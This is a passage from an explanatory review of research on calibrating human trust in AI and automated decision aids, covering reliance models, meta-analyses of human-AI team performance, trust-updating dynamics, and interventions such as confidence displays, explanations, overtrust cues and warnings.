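Here $\Phi$ converts a distance on the normal curve into a proportion, so $r_H=0.52$ and $r_A=0.84$ correspond to a user who is right 70% of the time and an aid that is right 80% of the time. $\beta$ is 1 if the user gives the aid's evidence as much weight as it deserves. Kong and colleagues call $\beta$ "trust", but it describes what users do with advice, which is closer to reliance.

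| Weight on the aid's evidence ($\beta$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the aid) | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% |
| 1 | 83.9% |
| 2 | 83.1% |
| Very large (always follows the aid) | 80.0% |

Even the ideal user scores only about 84%, so most of the gap between 80% and 94% cannot be closed here. Moderate errors in weighting the aid also make little difference: giving it half the ideal weight lowers the score by 1.4 percentage points, and giving it twice the ideal weight lowers it by 0.8. Over 100 cases, chance alone typically shifts a person's score by about 4 points, so a short experiment could easily miss the benefit of better calibration even if the theory is right.

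When a user and an aid rely on overlapping evidence, a user who doesn't notice the overlap can decide more accurately by trusting the aid less than its accuracy seems to justify. Suppose the accuracies are reversed, so that the user is right 80% of the time and the aid 70%, and the aid has no evidence that the user lacks. A user who treats the aid's opinion as independent counts the same evidence twice, and the user's accuracy drops to 78.6%. Halving the weight given to the aid's opinion brings it back up to 79.5%.

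### Testing the link directly

Some definitions of calibrated trust nearly guarantee that it improves decisions. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) defines perfectly calibrated trust as the ability to tell when the AI is right or wrong. It measures miscalibration as the difference in reward between the best possible opinions and the team's actual ones, so people who score better must have had better opinions. To find out whether calibration helps, researchers need to measure it separately from the decisions, for instance by asking people how often they think the AI is right.

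*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites work by Merritt and colleagues as evidence that people's trust in automation may not predict how well they detect its failures. This fits the ship example, since a person can know how accurate the aid is without knowing which cases it gets wrong.

How well people recognise a machine's errors depends partly on the cues it gives them. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, people received advice from an automated adviser. The experimenters measured calibration as $d'$, people's sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong advice. It improved over the experiment for people who heard vocal inflections that carried information about the adviser's performance, but not for those who heard a monotone or meaningless inflections. Trust ratings also correlated with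 behaviour when the inflections were informative, but hardly at all otherwise. Experience with a machine therefore may not improve calibration if nothing distinguishes its good advice from its bad advice. But since $d'$ is calculated from people's decisions to accept advice, the result can't show that accurate attitudes caused better decisions.

People also fall short of ideal performance when a machine is very reliable. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, sometimes with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared the results with seven statistical models of how two decision-makers might combine their judgements. People's sensitivity was closest to the two least efficient models and well below the statistical ideal. It made little difference whether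 the aid gave a plain answer or a graded one, even though a graded answer could have shown people when to rely on the aid less. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated this inefficiency with people searching X-ray images for knives.

These experiments show that people don't make full use of a machine's help, but poor calibration is only one possible reason. Someone could know exactly how accurate a machine is and still average its estimate with their own out of habit, as people may have done in Love and colleagues' experiment. Accurate trust can change people's results only if it changes what they do. Pooled studies found a weak link between trust ratings and use of the machine, and the Army aviator study detected none.

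### What the meta-analyses found

Many more experiments have compared the performance of people, machines and the two together without measuring trust. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences in performance as multiples of the standard deviation (Hedges' $g$).

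On average, people working with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$). But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g=-0.23$, 95% interval from -0.39 to -0.07).

When people were better than the AI, the human-AI combination did better than either alone ($g=0.46$), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g=-0.54$). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

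They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If errors on the hotel reviews were independent, someone could get 69% by following the AI on 78% of disagreements picked at random. The result therefore gives no sign that people knew when the AI was wrong. Choosing at random can't explain the bird result, because it would give between 73% and 81%. People must have had some idea of which birds the AI would get wrong, or used its suggestions to improve their own answers. They came fairly close to the 95% or so they would have got by choosing perfectly between their own answers and the AI's, if the errors were independent.

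The meta-analysis's result is consistent with the theory of calibrated trust but doesn't test it, since the meta-analysis didn't compare well-calibrated people with poorly calibrated ones. The baseline is also slightly biased against the combination of person and AI, because the combination has to beat whichever of the two scored higher alone. Even if they are equally good, luck will put one of them ahead in any given experiment and raise the score to beat.

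The type of task mattered too. Compared with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better, combinations did worse when people chose between fixed options ($g=-0.27$) and somewhat better when they created something, such as a text or an image ($g=0.19$). The gain on creation tasks wasn't significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Writing a report with an AI involves much more than accepting or rejecting its answer, so calibrated trust may explain less of how well people do it.

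### Newer evidence, with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g=-0.35$).

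The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. Removing eight unusual experiments out of 54 reduced the loss to -0.20, which was still significant. The agents may also have made mistakes that the checks missed, because people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it were probably well behind the best ones available in October 2026.

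Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This could be because dividing the work in advance spares people from judging each answer. But the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Participants typically completed about 30 trials in a single session, without practice or feedback on their answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that showed people the correct answer after each trial.

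When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, combinations tended to do slightly better than the stronger partner with this feedback ($g=0.12$) and slightly worse without it ($g=-0.17$). Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger in studies where the AI also explained its answers:

| AI explained its answers | Results | Combination against the better partner ($g$) |
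|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 148 | -0.31 |

An explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, so people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. That would explain the difference, but no study in the set varied feedback at random. The 24 results with both feedback and explanations may come from experiments that were easier for other reasons.

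### Choosing an answer and working one out

The ship example assumes that the user picks between two finished answers. Someone who talks to a chatbot can also ask it questions, notice a mistake in its reasoning and reach an answer that neither of them had at the start.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older AI models. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by an estimated 16.

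The Llama result is surprising because people improved a lot with a partner much worse than themselves. If errors were independent, a person who always chose correctly between their own answer and Llama's would score about 73%, and adding 16 points to 55.5% gives nearly that. People probably didn't choose almost perfectly, so the conversation probably helped them work out some answers. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

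Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and explanations but couldn't reply. These people got 21% to 38% of the gain they would have got by choosing perfectly. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. People also varied widely in how readily they deferred to the AI. Someone who defers a lot will look like a good partner for an accurate AI and a bad one for an inaccurate AI, even if they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both cases.

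In the conversations, some people were better partners than others, and their own ability didn't fully explain the difference. Riedl and Weidmann scored people's messages for signs of thinking about what the AI knew and intended. People with higher scores did better with the AI but no better alone. Knowing what a partner knows is close to the resolution that the ship's user needs. But the messages show how people work with an AI and don't directly measure trust. The study also didn't vary this skill experimentally.

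Kong and colleagues analysed the same conversations and estimated that people gave the AI's information only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. When they simulated people who gave it the right weight, accuracy rose by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and hardly at all with Llama. This is one of the few estimates of what calibration itself might add, and it is small compared with the 21 points that people gained on average from having an AI. But it comes from a simulation, and a model in which people only add up evidence can't capture everything that happens in a conversation.

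Riedl and Weidmann found that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, but Kong and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o would do better alone. The two analyses may differ in how they selected the answers or estimated GPT-4o's own accuracy. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is unclear whether people improved on GPT-4o's performance on these questions.

### When the machine is much better

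As a machine improves, a person has less to add and more to spoil. The next table keeps the user at 70% and assumes independent errors and evidence. The last column uses the weight of 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated:

| Machine alone | Perfect choice | Ideal weighing of the evidence | User who gives the machine too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.0% | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 90% | 97.0% | 91.7% | 87.8% |
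| 98% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 97.0% |

With the 98% machine, even an ideal user adds only 0.3 points, and an undertrusting user loses 1 point. The user and this machine disagree on about 31 cases in 100, and the machine is right in about 29 of them. Even a user who caught all of its errors would do worse than the machine alone if they also overruled it in more than about 5% of the disagreements where it was right.

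When a machine is more accurate than its user, calibrated trust still improves the result, mostly by stopping the user from interfering. Love and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. The participants were less accurate than the decision aid but preferred their own judgement. If they had trusted the aid as much as its record justified, they would have relied on their own judgement less and been more accurate.

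In the 2024 meta-analysis, people gained more from working with an AI when it was better than they were ($g=0.74$ compared with people alone), but in these cases the combination did worse than the AI alone. A company that only compares how its staff perform with and without AI would see the improvement but not that the AI would do better by itself. It might still keep people involved for legal or safety reasons.

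### Several machines, colleagues and updates

A person who supervises several machines has to divide their attention among them. Suppose four drones each classify 100 images. Three are right 95% of the time and the fourth is right 60% of the time, so together they make 55 errors. The supervisor has time to check 100 images and corrects every error found. Checking 25 images from each drone catches about 14 errors, while checking all 100 from the fourth drone catches 40.

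A supervisor who thinks the drones are right 86% of the time on average is calibrated for the group, but that average doesn't help them decide which drones to check. If the fourth drone's failures lead them to distrust all four equally, they will check the wrong drones. In Muir and Moray's simulated plant, operators' distrust of one component didn't spread to the others. But those components did different jobs, and it may be harder to keep separate impressions of four identical drones.

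Colleagues' opinions create a similar problem, because the team has to decide whose judgement to follow. *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) tested a rule for pairs of people operating a robot remotely, which was to follow whoever was more confident. The rule improved accuracy more when the pair's confidence better distinguished right decisions from wrong ones. The study measured people's confidence in themselves rather than trust in a machine, but the rule would have the same weakness if one partner were an AI, because a person would end up following an AI that always reported complete confidence, even when it was wrong.

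An update to an aid can make a user's well-calibrated trust out of date. Suppose an aid is right on 49 of 50 easy cases and 31 of 50 hard ones, which is 80% overall. Its user has learned this, so she follows the aid on the easy cases and does the hard ones herself, getting 40 of them right. Together they get 89 of the 100 cases right. An update then changes the aid's score to 42 on the easy cases and 43 on the hard ones, which is 85% overall. If the user carries on as before, the team gets only 82 right, although the aid has improved overall. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work by Bansal and colleagues that found a more capable AI can hurt a team's performance.

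In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people adapted when an aid for identifying colours went from 50% to 100% reliable or the reverse. But a drop from perfect to useless is much easier to notice than the change in the update example, where the aid improves overall but fails in new places. To catch the new failures, users would have to start checking easy cases again after each update, even though they had learned to trust the aid on them.

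## What helps people match their trust to a machine's reliability?

People learn how reliable a machine is mostly by using it. A careful user could count its successes and failures, but things unrelated to its accuracy also affect people's trust.

### How trust changes from one trial to the next

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tracked the trust of 75 people through 40 trials of a memory task. People first studied 150 pictures, and in each trial they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. An automated aid recommended one of the two, and they picked again. They learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid on a slider from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

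| Aid's advice | First answer | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | -3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | -4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | -5.0 |

The ratings showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. When people had the right answer first and the aid then gave wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and 3.7 if they ignored it, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases.

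They also showed a contrast effect, in which people judged the advice by comparing it with their own first answer. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a wrong answer and by 1.2 when it confirmed a right one. Wrong advice also seemed to lower trust more when people had been right at first (5.0 against 4.2), but this difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.07).

Both effects can lead people to trust equally accurate aids by different amounts. If an aid is wrong on 8 of 40 trials, a person who had the right answer each of those times but changed it would lose about 40 points of trust, while one who kept it would lose about 30. Because of the contrast effect, skilled users gain less trust from good advice than beginners do. That is reasonable if they are rating how much the aid helps them, but a mistake if they are rating how often it is right.

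Yang and colleagues also found that failures changed trust about three times as much as successes did. Someone keeping an accurate count would show a similar difference, so it is not necessarily a bias. If an aid has been right 80% of the time, a failure lowers its running average four times as much as a success raises it, because the failure is further from the average. Despite the biases, average trust after the last trial rose with the aid's reliability: 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

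### A simple model of updating

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a model in which people keep two running totals, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures:

$$\text{trust}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Each success adds a weight $w_s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds a weight $w_f$ to $\beta$. Here is what happens to a user who starts with totals of 60 and 40, using weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure:

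| Event | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Three successes | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| A failure | 120 | 90 | 57% |
| Four successes | 200 | 90 | 69% |
| A failure | 200 | 140 | 59% |
| A success | 220 | 140 | 61% |

After the first failure, the user would need eight successes in a row to get back to 75%. If failures had the same weight as successes, three would be enough. The second failure lowers trust less than the first because the totals have grown.

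If the machine's reliability $r$ stays the same, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}$$

With equal weights this equals $r$, so trust ends up calibrated. With weights of 20 and 50, trust in an 80% reliable machine settles at 62%, and further use doesn't correct it. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) fitted a related model and got weights of 3.79 and 4.54, which would give 77% in this formula.

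Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who each rated their trust in a set of drones 100 times. Its predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. But some people's trust swung up and down in ways the model didn't predict, and four reported very low trust almost throughout.

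The model assumes the machine's reliability never changes. After 1,000 straight successes, one failure would lower the user's trust only from 99.8% to 99.6%. That adjustment would be much too slow if the machine had just broken down.

### Does a machine have to be at least 70% reliable?

Yang and colleagues kept their aid at least 70% reliable because Wickens and Dixon had estimated, in a 2007 meta-analysis, that automation starts to improve people's performance at about 70% reliability. Wickens and Dixon also suggested that less reliable automation may make performance worse.

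There is no fixed level of reliability above which an aid helps, because that level depends on how accurate people are without it. On yes-or-no questions, always following an aid that is right 65% of the time helps someone who would get 55% right alone, but always following one that is right 75% of the time hurts someone who would get 90% right alone. The level also depends on how serious each kind of error is.

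Yu and colleagues (2017) looked at trust instead of performance. People used an aid that was always right for 30 trials, then was right 90%, 80% or 70% of the time in blocks of 30 trials, in random order. Trust declined steadily in the 70% block but not in the other two. Trust may decline only when reliability falls below some threshold, but nine errors in 30 trials are also easier to notice than three or six. Some people went straight from 100% to 70%, so they may have reacted to the sudden drop.

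Trust may also depend on how reliable a machine is at first. In an online experiment on judging colours, an aid improved from 50% to 100% reliable in six steps, but people's trust in it fell. In a later group whose aid started at 70%, trust rose as the aid improved. The updating model can't explain the first result, since it predicts that trust would recover as successes became more common. But participants never learned whether their answers were right, so those who started with the 50% aid may not have noticed that it had improved.

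### Three effects an intervention can have

An intervention can lower people's trust in general, raise it in general, or help them tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones. Only the last of these improves resolution, or how well trust separates more reliable cases from less reliable ones. These made-up figures show the difference in terms of reliance:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
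|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Lower trust | 66% | 33% | 0.9 |
| Higher trust | 90% | 67% | 0.8 |
| Better judgement | 85% | 35% | 1.4 |

A general change can still be useful, but only for people whose trust needs to move in that direction.

### Showing the machine's confidence

If a machine is more confident when it is right, showing its confidence gives people a reason to trust some of its answers more than others. Research on this began well before chatbots. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* cites work by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated confidence information improved both trust calibration and the human-machine team's performance.

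Language models make it harder for people to match their trust to a machine's reliability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that these models are often overconfident, so their confidence may be a poor signal of whether they are right. Even a good signal may not reach the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes a "discrimination gap", in which the model's internal confidence separates its likely right answers from its likely wrong ones better than people do.

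In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested 400 people on difficult logic questions and on estimating the number of beans in a jar. People answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. In one version, red highlighting marked words the model had been unsure about. The highlighting mostly lowered reliance in general. On the logic questions, people who saw it followed wrong advice less often, and they also seemed to follow right advice less often, although that second difference wasn't significant. On the bean estimates, they were less willing to adopt good advice in full.

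Highlighting had the opposite effect in an experiment by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. The 192 participants received eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw uncertain words highlighted, a second saw an uncertainty score for each step of the argument, a third saw one score for the whole answer, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

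| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Highlighting raised people's agreement with the model by about 6 percentage points, whether the model was right or wrong. Scores for each step didn't significantly change agreement, but people checked less when they saw them. They clicked on links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. None of the displays significantly improved people's accuracy. The researchers deliberately used the model's own uncertainty estimates without selecting good ones, so a more accurate signal might have helped more.

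Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that a confidence label carrying no information influenced people's accuracy ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. Most people also saw a label of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62.

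After people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Interviews with eight other people suggest that users can also misread confidence indicators. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

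### Explanations and sources

An explanation helps when people can check it. Someone who knows some physics may notice that a chatbot has multiplied where it should have divided, but someone who doesn't may find both right and wrong answers more convincing just because the chatbot gave reasons. Reviewing earlier research in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) report that explanations have increased reliance without improving people's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. That fits the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, in which explanations were associated with better results only when people also learned the correct answers.

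According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when they don't support the answer well. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which checking the sources made people better at judging when to rely on an AI, although they still sometimes relied on it too much. This improvement in resolution depends on people opening the links, and other studies found that they often don't.

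In Warren and colleagues' experiment, one group saw sources only as icons in a screenshot, so they couldn't open them. They still reported slightly more trust (0.16 standard deviations) than people who saw a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than people who saw no indicator.

### Seeing failures in training

A demonstration in which everything works can lead people to trust a machine too much. In the updating model, a user who starts at 60% trust would reach 87% after ten successes. If the machine is 80% reliable, a more typical session would have eight successes and two failures, and the user would end at 61%. Training with failures would therefore replace this user's overtrust with undertrust, because the model gives failures more weight than successes.

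Good evidence shows that failures lower trust. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which trust dropped sharply after an aid that had worked 20 times failed once or twice. To improve resolution, training would also have to show people the conditions in which the machine fails. A pilot who sees an autopilot struggle in gusts but not in calm air learns when to take over. Seeing the same number of unexplained failures would only teach the pilot to trust it less.

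Tutorials are a less direct way to teach people about failures. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which tutorials on machine learning reduced over-reliance, but the effects of such interventions varied by task and user.

### Answering before seeing the advice

People who answer a question before they see a machine's advice can compare the advice with their own answer. Answering first is one of several designs, called cognitive forcing, that make people think before they accept advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that such designs may reduce over-reliance but take more effort. However, answering first doesn't reliably improve decisions. It made no clear difference to accuracy in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting re-arrests.

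Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing the model's advice, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of answering first. On the logic questions, people got 36.0% right alone and 46.1% right after the advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, so they achieved about 40% of the possible gain.

One version of the advice left out the conclusion, so people had to work out which answer it supported. On both tasks, they became better at keeping their own answer when the advice was bad, but they took significantly longer. On the bean estimates, they also ignored good advice more often by one measure, perhaps because some decided the remaining arithmetic wasn't worth the effort.

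### Cues triggered by overtrust

A machine could also give a cue only when someone seems to trust it too much. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada tested this with the pothole-inspecting drone, whose reliability fell from 90% to 50% in bad weather. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's reliability. In four of the five groups, people who kept choosing automatic inspection in bad weather also got a cue: a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

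| Group | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, bad weather | Accuracy, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

When the weather worsened, all four groups with cues significantly changed their behaviour, but the group without a cue didn't, even though the indicator showed the drop in reliability. The written message worked best, perhaps because it referred to the choice people were making.

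People who saw the message were also better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them ($d'$ of 0.92 against 0.38 without a cue), but the differences in accuracy between the groups weren't significant. This $d'$ measures how well people and the drone together detected potholes, so it can't show whether people got better at recognising the drone's mistakes. Switching to manual inspection would explain most of the improvement, since people were right almost 90% of the time when they inspected by hand, while the drone was right only 50% of the time.

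The cues reduced reliance when it should have fallen, which a general warning can't do. But the system needed information about when the drone was unreliable and how well people could do the job themselves. The weather also never improved again, so it's unknown whether people would have gone back to the drone once it was reliable. The experiment didn't test cues for undertrust. Of the 194 people who started, 78 were excluded because they inspected too few sites.

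### Warnings about what AI gets wrong

Warnings are easy to add, and most chatbots already have one. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, one group saw a reminder below each piece of advice to verify it. On the logic questions, this reminder was the only intervention that significantly improved the study's measure of appropriate reliance, which divides the share of right advice people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow.

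That ratio can improve simply because people become more cautious. In the table of made-up figures, lower trust raises it from 1.6 to 2.0, although sensitivity hardly changes. The disclaimer seems to have done more than make people cautious, because they followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often. But the result comes from only two logic questions, and the disclaimer didn't improve appropriate reliance on the bean estimates. People may also learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

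In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported testing much more detailed warnings for people who look up health information. They had 500 American adults read the same five scripted conversations with a chatbot. The comparison group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". The others first went through a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some cards were specifically about health, and some people also read about how language models produce these errors.

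The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered it more than general ones. Learning how the errors arise made no significant difference (p = 0.07). But people had just read about the risks and rated their importance, so some may have reported less trust because they thought the researchers expected it.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a language model. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, which wasn't a significant difference. Many people wrote that they should be careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

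The effect also depended on how much people knew about AI. In the comparison group, those who did worst on two questions about AI trusted language models most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people who did worst on the questions, which brought it closer to the trust of those who knew more. The cards raised confidence about when to rely on AI only among people who knew more about it. These comparisons were exploratory, and two questions are a crude test of knowledge.

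People who saw the cards also became less inclined to choose a language model over a web search for medical questions and for help managing a disability or health condition. They still preferred language models for emotional companionship. This distinction may be sensible, since bad medical advice is more dangerous than clumsy sympathy. Alternatively, people may value companionship enough to ignore the risks.

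The experiment clearly lowered trust, but the researchers didn't test whether people could tell good health answers from bad ones. They also didn't compare people's trust with how often language models answer health questions correctly, so the results can't show whether 2.73 was closer to the right level than 3.13.
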